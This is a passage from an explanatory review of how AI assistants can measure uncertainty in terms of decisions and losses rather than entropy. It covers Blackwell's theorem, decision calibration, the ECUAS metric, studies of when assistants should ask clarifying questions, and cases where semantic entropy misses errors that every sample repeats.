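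An assistant that acts must do more than report probabilities. If it sorts messages for a clinic, it must put the parent's message in the urgent queue or the routine one, and either choice implies a view of how much worse one mistake is than the other. Jeffrey allowed for this by saying that the scientist could make a separate decision for each use. The assistant then needs to know the losses for each use, including losses to other people the decision affects. The more it does for a user, the harder it is to avoid measuring uncertainty over decisions.

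### When one source is better for everyone

Sometimes one source of information is better than another whatever the decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, which counts one source as more informative than a second if, for every set of actions and losses, a person can achieve with the first anything they can achieve with the second.

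Blackwell's theorem states that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone who sees the first could imitate the second by adding randomness. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951 and for the general case in 1953. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds a third equivalent condition: on average, the first source lowers every concave measure of uncertainty by at least as much as the second.

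For example, one of the earlier meningitis tests gives the right result 90% of the time and another 80%. Anyone with the 90% test's result can reverse it at random one time in eight, which leaves it right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. The 90% test is therefore at least as good as the 80% test, whatever the losses.

Most pairs of sources cannot be ranked like this. Suppose a cautious test never misses meningitis but gives a false alarm for half of the children with a mild illness, while a strict test never gives a false alarm but misses half of the meningitis cases. Adding randomness to the results of either test cannot reproduce the results of the other.

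The parent in case B should choose the cautious test. It comes back negative 47.5% of the time, which rules out meningitis and spares the family an unnecessary visit. Avoiding that visit is worth 10, so the test is worth 0.475 × 10 = 4.75. The strict test is worth nothing to them because a negative result still leaves a 2.6% chance of meningitis, so they should see a doctor either way.

A clinic on a remote island must instead decide whether to call the only air ambulance for the same child. An unnecessary flight adds 500 to the loss, and failing to send a child with meningitis adds 900, so the clinic should call only if the chance of meningitis is above 36%. A positive result from the cautious test raises the chance to only 9.5%, so the clinic still shouldn't call. A positive result from the strict test makes meningitis certain, and calling then avoids a loss of 900 in 2.5% of cases, or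 22.5 on average.

| | Cautious test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the parent (EVSI) | 4.75 | 0 |
| Value to the island clinic (EVSI) | 0 | 22.5 |
| Expected fall in entropy (bits) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Anyone who chose by entropy would give both of them the strict test, which is useless to the parent. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) discusses more extreme pairs of sources, in which one lowers entropy more than the other whatever the starting probabilities, but is still worse for some decision. Any single number that ranks all sources, including entropy and the parent's EVSI, will therefore favour some users over others.

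### Answers kept for decisions not yet foreseen

Merging meaning classes is a form of garbling, because a merged class can't be split again without the original answers. Keeping the classes separate leaves the option of merging them later.

In case A, all four illnesses call for care at home, so a record grouped by action would contain only "care at home, 100%". Suppose a pregnant relative who visited the family hears about the rash a week later. Fifth disease and chickenpox can both harm a pregnancy, and the original answers gave them a combined probability of 50%. The pragmatic entropy of zero was correct for the parent, but a record of only the action would be useless to the relative. An organisation that expects to use answers for purposes it cannot foresee should keep the answers and measure uncertainty over decisions once it knows what the decision is.

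An AI system may still need to identify which questions deserve more investigation before anyone has a use for the answers. In an early paper on measuring the information from an experiment, Lindley recommended Shannon's measure, entropy, when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, give a reason for using it. The expected fall in entropy equals the expected gain in accuracy, if accuracy means the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

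The equality holds only on average, and a particular result can raise entropy while leaving people better informed. In one of Roche and Shogenji's examples, the leading hypothesis has a probability of 60% and four rivals have 10% each. An experiment then makes all five equally likely. Entropy rises from 1.77 to 2.32 bits, but the researchers have learned that the leading hypothesis is no more likely than its rivals. If a second source has this effect on a set of stored answers, the higher entropy is no reason to discard that source.

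### Probabilities that many users can rely on

Jeffrey's solution works only if the probabilities are reliable. Correct probabilities would serve everyone, but no model always gives them. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked for a weaker property that would still let users with different losses rely on the same predictions.

The strictest form of calibration considers all the cases that receive the same set of predicted probabilities and requires each state to occur among them with exactly the predicted frequency. With many possible states, few cases share the same set of predictions, so checking this takes an impractical amount of data. Decision calibration requires only that the predictions give the right average losses for a chosen class of decision problems. For every loss $\ell$ in the class, and every rule $\delta$ that would be best for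 some loss in the class, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat p(x)}\left[\ell(\delta(\hat p(x)),\hat z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p^*(x)}\left[\ell(\delta(\hat p(x)),z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a case, $\hat p(x)$ the predicted probabilities, $p^*(x)$ the true ones, and $\delta$ a rule that turns predictions into actions. The left side is the average loss users would expect if they believed the predictions, and the right side is the average loss they would actually incur.

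This guarantees that users cannot do better on average by following a rule designed for another loss function in the class, and that they know in advance how much they will lose on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls guarantees of this kind "no regrets" and "no surprises".

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 children a 5% chance of meningitis, and all their parents see a doctor. If 50 of the children have it, the average loss is 14.5, as expected. If 200 have it, the parents made the right choice, but the average loss is 28, which is higher than expected. If only 5 have it, the average loss is 10.45, and the parents will regret the visits because the average loss would have been 5 if they had stayed at home.

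Zhao and colleagues make the property achievable by limiting how many actions a user can choose from. Their algorithm divides the predictions into groups, one for each action, and searches for the division with the largest average errors. It then corrects the predictions in each group and repeats. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and states.

They tested the correction on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the original model's true loss was generally much greater than its predictions implied, and after correction the two nearly matched. With 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions, the gap also narrowed, but the losses fell only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of the loss to expect.

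The guarantees apply to averages over a population, so a hospital can rely on them for its patients as a group but cannot promise any one patient a low expected loss. Calibrated predictions can also be uninformative, as in Simeone's example of a predictor that ignores the evidence and always gives the overall rate. If 5% of children with rashes had meningitis, a model that gave 5% for every child would be perfectly calibrated, but parents would learn nothing from it about their own child.

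Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a forecaster who knows nothing about the users' losses except that they are bounded. The forecaster gives a probability $p_t$ for each of $T$ yes-or-no events, and the outcome $z_t$ is 1 or 0. Let $L_u(p,z)$ be the loss of user $u$ who acts on the forecast $p$ when the outcome is $z$, and let $\beta$ be the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is

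$$\mathrm{UCal}=\sup_u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L_u(p_t,z_t)-L_u(\beta,z_t)\right]$$

This is the most that any user could lose by following the forecasts instead of always acting on the overall frequency. If the error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, $T$, every user's average disadvantage shrinks towards zero. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose expected error grows at most in proportion to the square root of $T$, so a hundred times as many forecasts reduce the bound on the average to a tenth. Ordinary calibration gives users the same protection, but no method can achieve calibration that fast.

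Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can do well on one standard loss, such as squared error, and still harm some users. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% is right on 40 of the wet days and 40 of the dry ones. The average squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day. One user loses 1 by taking an unnecessary precaution and 9 by being caught unprepared. If this user follows the forecasts, they are unprepared on ten days and take unnecessary precautions on another ten, for a total loss of 100. Taking precautions every day would have led to a loss of only 50. For any bounded score, forecasts can do as well as always giving the overall frequency and still leave some user substantially worse off.

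For yes-or-no events, checking only users who switch between two actions at a single probability is enough to estimate the U-calibration error to within a factor of two. This shortcut fails when there are more than two possible outcomes, because forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still lead some users to bad decisions. A model that lists several illnesses would need a harder check that covers other kinds of users too.

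A free-form answer may have no fixed list of outcomes to check. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore judge a text by the predictions its readers make. They trained Meta's open model Llama 2 7B to write statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", and rewarded texts that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. This model was about as accurate as versions trained for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The method brings Jeffrey's proposal closer to ordinary chatbot answers.

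### Averaging over the cost of rejecting an answer

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to a user who can either accept an answer or reject it, for example by asking a person instead. Its metric, ECUAS ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"), scores a whole system on test questions with known answers, so it can be used to compare ways of measuring uncertainty but not to measure how uncertain a new answer is.

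In the simplest version, accepting a wrong answer has a cost of 1, accepting a right one has a cost of 0, and rejecting any answer has a cost of $\gamma$. If $u$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, the user should reject it when $u$ is greater than $\gamma$, a rule that goes back to work by Chow in 1957. Since the developer doesn't know $\gamma$, ECUAS adds up the costs for all values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. For questions with an unlimited number of possible answers, this gives

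$$C_0=\begin{cases}u & \text{if right}\\ u-\ln u & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}\qquad C_1=\begin{cases}u^2 & \text{if right}\\ 1+(1-u)^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer given with 95% confidence has $u=0.05$ and scores 3.05 with $n=0$ and 1.90 with $n=1$. At 50% confidence, it scores 1.19 with $n=0$ and 1.25 with $n=1$. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, because that setting penalises confident mistakes most heavily. As $n$ increases, the score approaches the plain error rate and confidence has little effect on it.

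They applied ECUAS to 455 TriviaQA questions and marked the answers by hand, after finding that errors in automatic marking greatly affected the ranking of systems. They took each model's confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens, from P(True), or from a number that the model stated. The table gives the scores for $n=0$, where lower is better:

| Model | Token probabilities | P(True) | Stated confidence |
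|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.823 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.584 | 0.430 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.272 | 0.573 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.213 | 0.449 | 0.503 |

With $n=1$, token probabilities did best with three of the four models, and stated confidence was ahead with the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With $n=128$, stated confidence did best with all four, because the answers given with it contained slightly fewer errors. The best method can therefore depend on $n$, which is an assumption about how much users lose when an answer is rejected. Averaging over possible losses makes this assumption visible but doesn't remove it. In Frankel and Kamenica's analysis, entropy also weights thresholds in a particular way.

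The same framework explains why grouping answers by meaning improves uncertainty scores. In the example of the French capital, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. If each wording is scored separately, "Paris" has an uncertainty of 0.5, and a user whose loss from rejecting an answer is 0.3 would reject it. But the loss from accepting an answer depends on whether its meaning is right, and the two wordings form one meaning class with a probability of 0.9. The correct uncertainty is 0.1, so the user should accept. If the loss is logarithmic instead, the same reasoning leads to the entropy of the meaning classes, which is semantic entropy. The TriviaQA comparison doesn't test this explanation, since none of the three methods groups answers by meaning.

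The explanation also depends on a decision. Grouping by meaning is right here because answers that mean the same thing receive the same penalty. If the penalty depended on what the user did next, the same derivation would lead to grouping by action. Estienne and colleagues leave the choice of penalty for wrong answers to others, and warn that an uncertainty score designed for one penalty may lead to worse decisions under another.

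### When the assumed losses are wrong

An assistant could also ask users about their losses or infer them from what users say and do. Either method may get the losses wrong, and how much harm this does depends on the probabilities in the case. For the parent, missing meningitis adds 90 times as much loss as an unnecessary visit. If the assistant assumed a ratio of 9 to 1, it would recommend a doctor only when the chance of meningitis was above 10%. In case B it would then wrongly advise staying at home, with an expected loss of 50 instead of 14.5.

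If the AI assumed a ratio of 900 to 1, it would recommend seeing a doctor whenever the chance of meningitis was above 0.1%. Its advice in case B would be right, but a parent whose child had a 0.5% chance of meningitis would make an unnecessary visit, with an expected loss of 10.45 instead of 5.

A wrong ratio changes the advice only when the probability lies between the assumed switching point and the true one. In that range the extra expected loss is $|910p-10|$, which is at most 81 for the tenfold underestimate and 9 for the tenfold overestimate. Assuming the worst has the smaller maximum loss, but Jeffrey's objection to the strictest standard applies to it too. If there were seven children with a 0.5% chance for every one with a 5% chance, the overestimate would do more harm in total than the underestimate.

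Wrong losses also distort EVPI, the measure that should prompt a check. Using the ratio of 9 to 1, the assistant calculates an EVPI of 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 in case B. But if the parent follows its advice and stays at home, perfect information would actually reduce the expected loss by 45. The assistant therefore understates the value of a check tenfold in a case where its advice is wrong. Semantic entropy avoids this error because it doesn't use losses, but at 0.29 bits it wouldn't make case B a top priority for checking either.

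The assistant may not need to know the user's exact losses. Suppose a parent saw a doctor when the chance of meningitis was 5% and stayed at home when it was 0.1%. Those choices imply that the parent considers a missed case between 19 and 999 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Every ratio in that range leads to the same advice when the probability is above 5% or below 0.1%, so the assistant needs to ask about losses only when the probability falls in between.

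This inference assumes that the parent knew the probabilities. A parent who stayed at home when the chance of meningitis was 5% may have believed it was 0.1%, and the assistant would mistake a false belief for a lack of concern. Asking directly avoids that error, but few people could say how many unnecessary visits are as bad as one missed case of meningitis. Questions about the situation are easier to answer. Someone with cooked rice in the fridge knows when they put it there, and that may be enough to decide whether to eat it, without any figure for how bad food poisoning would be.

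## Experiments on asking, checking and deciding

An assistant that measures uncertainty over decisions has to estimate probabilities and losses to decide whether a question is worth asking, and it may get both wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 test whether this approach still gives better results than simpler rules.

### Asking only when a question is worth its price

Dong and colleagues built an assistant that calculates the value of a question before asking it. The assistant starts with a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases, and has a language model give each one a probability. The model then writes a few questions, each with a fixed set of replies, and predicts how the user would reply if a given disease were the true one, repeating this for every disease. For every possible reply, the assistant adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model re-estimate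 the probabilities. It uses these estimates to calculate the question's expected value of sample information (EVSI), with the simulated reply in place of a test result.

The assistant subtracts a penalty for the user's effort from each question's value and asks the question with the highest remaining value. If no question is worth the effort, it acts.

The researchers tried the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

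- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five of their earlier choices
- buying a product online from a request that leaves out details such as size or colour

They compared the value-of-information rule with four simpler rules: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table compares it with whichever of the four did best. Scores are in points, and higher is better. The guessing score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

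| Model | Task | Price per question | Value of information | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Guessing | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (up to 20 questions) |
| GPT-4.1 | Guessing | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
| GPT-4.1 | Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) |
| GPT-4.1 | Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) |
| GPT-4.1 | Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence) |
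| GPT-4.1 | Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guessing | 0.01 | 7.38 | 5.96 (model decides) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guessing | 0.05 | 4.05 | 3.79 (model decides) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flights | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.24 (90% confidence) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flights | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.21 (model decides) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shopping | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 (4 questions) |
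| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shopping | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 (70% confidence) |

The value-of-information rule won seven of these comparisons, tied two and narrowly lost three. The comparisons put the rule at a disadvantage, because the best simpler rule changes from row to row and nobody would know in advance which one to use. Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, and they probably counted narrow losses as matches.

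The paper highlights the contrast between the 14.14 points in the first row and 11.49 for a 90% confidence threshold, but asking up to 20 questions every time scored higher than both. It also highlights its largest reported advantage, 1.36 points, which comes from a separate comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash at a question penalty of 0.05. There the rule scored 5.01 and five fixed questions scored 3.65. The table above gives different scores for the same model, game and penalty, with a lead of only 0.26 over the best simpler rule.

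The separate comparison also includes higher penalties for asking, at which the rule lost. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a 50% confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities should not, on average, do worse by asking than by not asking, so this one probably overestimated the value of its questions.

The rule's main advantage is that it adjusts to the stakes. If a question would raise the chance of a correct guess by 2 percentage points, it is worth 0.02 points in the animal game and 0.2 points in a diagnosis. With a deduction of 0.05 points per question, the assistant should ask it only in the diagnosis. With GPT-4.1 and that deduction, the rule and the 90% threshold did equally well on animals, and the rule's whole lead came from the diagnoses, where it asked eight questions each and got 78% right,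 while the threshold stopped after six or seven and got 65% right.

A person could have made a similar adjustment by hand. Asking ten questions for every diagnosis and using a 70% confidence threshold for every animal would have scored 8.96, close to the rule's 9.07. The rule gives a good balance without anyone having to search for it, which is useful when an assistant handles many kinds of task.

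The experiment is less informative about decisions like the parent's in case B, because every wrong diagnosis scored zero. Mistaking meningitis for a mild virus was no worse than the reverse, so within a single diagnosis the rule's loss was exact-match loss multiplied by ten. The results support spending more effort where more is at stake, but the experiment didn't test whether an assistant can weigh one kind of mistake against another.

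### Better answers or lower entropy

None of the simpler rules in that study used entropy. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address the dispute more directly by comparing two versions of one assistant. Both versions keep five weighted guesses about what the user meant and simulate the replies to possible questions. The value-of-information version rates a question by how much it should improve the final answer, while the information-gain version uses how much it should lower the entropy of the guesses. Both subtract a penalty for messages that exceed a word limit.

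The test questions were ambiguous, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. GPT-4o mini played a user with one meaning in mind and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one variant the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. The table shows results with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, using the best-scoring settings of the two versions. "Exchanges" are questions plus corrections.

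| Rule | Questions (answer is final) | Quality | Exchanges (user can correct) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| No questions | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the answer was final, the value-of-information version gave slightly better answers than the information-gain version after about the same number of questions. The difference of 0.013 is small, but there was little room for improvement, since even a model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. Asking questions closed 47% of the gap to that score in the value-of-information version and 36% in the information-gain version.

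When the user could correct the answer, information gain scored slightly higher on quality than value of information but needed almost twice as many exchanges. Results with GPT-5.4 mini were similar. When answers were final, the two entropy-based rules nearly matched value of information on quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The evidence that value of information reduces the number of questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

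Allowing corrections shows why the rules differ. If the user can easily correct a mistake, it does less harm, so asking a question beforehand is worth less. With the same word limits in both variants, the value-of-information version averaged 4.4 questions per conversation without corrections, and 2.2 questions and 1.3 corrections with them. The entropy of the guesses doesn't depend on how easy a mistake is to fix, and the rule that waits for low entropy asked more questions when corrections were allowed.

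Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check the simulated user and the grading. People agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. When people preferred one of two answers, the grader's choice matched theirs in 41 of 57 cases. This makes the grader a weak basis for conclusions about differences of 0.01.

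The researchers also tested the value-of-information version on simulated household tasks, such as cooking breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The test didn't include an information-gain version, so it shows only that the method works well against other ways of deciding when to ask.

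Sometimes one answer can cover every meaning of a question. When asked the question about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the story. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The user's meaning was still uncertain, but learning it would hardly have improved the answer. However, the grader did not penalise length, and a person who wanted one name might have preferred a question to a list.

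### How people decide whether to ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, studied this choice in people. They gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The participant could list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want each type or almost certain to want one type.

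When both types of customer were equally likely, the entropy was 1 bit whether the bar had four drinks or eight. Uncertainty about the customer made participants ask more often with eight drinks, but had no reliable effect with four, because they could simply list them all. If people went by entropy alone, the number of drinks would have made no difference.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) accounts for this pattern. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the customer wants the less likely type, and let $\delta$ be the loss from reciting the full list, on a scale where offering the wrong type has a loss of 1. Someone who doesn't ask can either guess, with an expected loss of $\varepsilon$, or recite everything, with a loss of $\delta$. Knowing what the customer wants would reduce the loss to zero, so

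$$\text{EVPI}=\min(\varepsilon,\delta)$$

The values that best fitted the participants' choices were 0.49 and 0.17 for $\varepsilon$, and 0.32 and 0.11 for $\delta$:

| | Eight drinks | Four drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Either type equally likely | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| One type almost certain | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A model based on these values predicted the choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of listing. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction, such as getting a pot from one of several cupboards. Some uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Making mistakes much more serious, as when the task was to break down a door, raised the rating by only 4 or 5 points. People therefore took the stakes into account, but gave them much less weight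 than uncertainty.

### Which missing facts change the plan

The assistants built by Dong and by Nguyen-Hien used a language model to estimate the value of a question. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, instead used problems for which software can calculate the value of a fact. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The assistant gets a request and incomplete records. An operator has other facts, which the assistant can learn only by asking about a specific person or object.

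A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. To measure how much a hidden fact $h$ matters, the software looks for the single plan that does least badly whether or not the fact holds:

$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $\theta_0$ is the problem without the fact, and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it. The result, called the regret, is zero when the same plan is best either way, as EVPI is, but it does not depend on how likely the fact is. With the parent's losses, if the chance of meningitis fell from 5% to 0.1%, the EVPI would fall from 9.5 to 0.9 while the regret would stay at 10.

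In one task, the assistant plans a blend of sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose is also unfavorable, but it changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093, so only the price of maltose is worth asking about.

Most of the facts that affect the best plan are paired with one that sounds just as important but doesn't affect it. In a task with two vehicles, the best plan depends on the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline but not on the second's 10:40 deadline. An assistant that understands its own plan should ask about the first vehicle.

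The researchers tested four models, each with and without the hidden facts. The losses in the table are for the first plan, before any feedback:

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it has to ask | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Irrelevant counterparts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
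| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could plan almost perfectly when it had the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from facts it failed to find out. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones.

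These results show that current models are poor at picking out the facts that matter to a decision, and that this failure leads to worse decisions. They don't show that a value-of-information rule would do better, because Tang and colleagues did not test an assistant that chose questions by regret, though they suggest one as a natural next step. Such an assistant would first have to guess what the hidden facts might be, whereas the software that calculated the regrets already had them.

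It would also have to look more than one question ahead. In the task with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride has a regret of zero for someone who has only the records, but 0.141 for someone who knows all the other facts. The methods of Dong and of Nguyen-Hien value one question at a time, so they could dismiss a fact that matters only in combination with others.

Ask2Decide also provides evidence that simulated users correct mistakes more fully than people do. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the fact 48% of the time, and tested the four models with it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant asked fewer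 questions by relying on corrections from a simulated user, and the reduction might be smaller with people who say only that an answer is wrong.

### No direct test of semantic entropy

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which semantic entropy and a value-of-information rule guide the same decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use entropy to measure uncertainty about what the user meant, not how far the model's answers differ. Tomov and colleagues compared semantic entropy with Bayes risk, but they judged the results by the quality of the answers rather than by what happened to a user who acted on them.

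Semantic entropy already guides some decisions. *CLAIM* (2026) pools answers from several models, groups them by meaning, and uses the entropy of the groups to decide whether to ask the user for clarification. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. It worked better than measures of question difficulty on the GSM8K word problems, but did worse than chance on artificial arithmetic problems.

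A value-of-information calculation can show whether semantic entropy is worth measuring, since even a good signal may not be worth the cost of obtaining it. In the routing study, the small model has to write about ten answers to each question before the system can calculate the entropy, and at the best setting the system still passes 56% of the questions to the large model. The system therefore pays for about ten small-model answers per question to avoid 44% of the calls to the large model, which saves money only if a call to the large model costs more than about 23 times as much as one answer from the small model.

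*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) argues that entropy can stand in for the value of information. The paper considers an AI agent that can have its next step checked before taking it. If a check corrects a mistake with probability $\rho$, and a correction improves the outcome by $\gamma$ on average, the expected gain from checking is roughly

$$P(\text{wrong})\times\rho\times\gamma$$

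If the agent's entropy over its possible actions is $H$ bits, its most probable action has a probability of at least $2^{-H}$, so low entropy guarantees a low chance that this action is wrong. If $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are about the same for every decision, the agent can use entropy to choose which steps to check.

The argument fails when the stakes vary. Suppose a check always corrects a mistake. The check is worth 45 to a parent in case B who would otherwise stay at home. It is worth only 0.5 for a trivia question with two equally likely answers, where a mistake has a loss of 1. Ranking by entropy would put the trivia question first, because its entropy is 1 bit and that of the parent's question is 0.29 bits.

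A fair direct test would therefore need decisions with different stakes. If every mistake were equally bad, the two rules would often choose the same answers to check, and the experiment would reveal little. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field using a core set of 120 papers. They similarly call for researchers to judge measures of uncertainty by whether they improve decisions, as well as by how well they correlate with errors.

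### What people check when they can see the uncertainty

When a person does the checking, the result also depends on how they respond to the uncertainty measure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight difficult medical questions to 192 people in the United States, none of whom had a medical job. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer.

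The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, which the model had written itself. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded in red.

The diagram reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 56% with no display to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. Some participants may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. However, participants who saw the diagram did not agree with the model more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The single score also lowered people's confidence but did not significantly change how often they checked.

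Shading the words, by contrast, raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, although it was meant to draw attention to doubtful words. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Since half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out.

No display significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and some participants got the answer wrong even after searching carefully. A check has little EVSI when the person doing it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, however well the measure picks out the answers to check.

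The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of how the researchers produced and displayed the scores. The shading used token probabilities, while the other displays used the model's own statements, and a diagram differs from coloured text in many ways. None of the displays showed semantic entropy or how serious a mistake would be, so the study didn't test whether people would check more wisely if they could see the stakes.

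## Whether sampled answers show what the model does not know

Semantic entropy and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) are usually computed from the same sampled answers, so a fault in the sample affects both. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked Falcon 40B, an open model, who created the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff. The sampled answers all had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero, but the model answered Charles Dickens and the correct answer is Wilkie Collins.

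A calculation that includes losses fails in the same way. If every sampled answer about the child's rash names a mild virus, the EVPI is zero too, even if the child has meningitis.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed, but 0.46 for errors that all the samples shared. The second figure nearly follows from the definition of semantic entropy, since a shared error has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower. It is more useful to know how often all the samples share an error.

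Repeated wrong answers may be common in models with further training to follow instructions, which includes nearly all chatbots. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took confident errors from such models and drew ten new answers to each question. In 68.4% of cases, the model repeated the same invented name. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models without the further training and 0.51 on models with it. But the instruction-trained version of Falcon 40B scored between 0.73 and 0.84 in tests by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, so the drop isn't universal. The confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were concentrated among little-known subjects, where semantic entropy may do worse.

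Reasoning before answering also makes errors more alike. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average, so a reasoning model may still make fewer unanimous errors in total.

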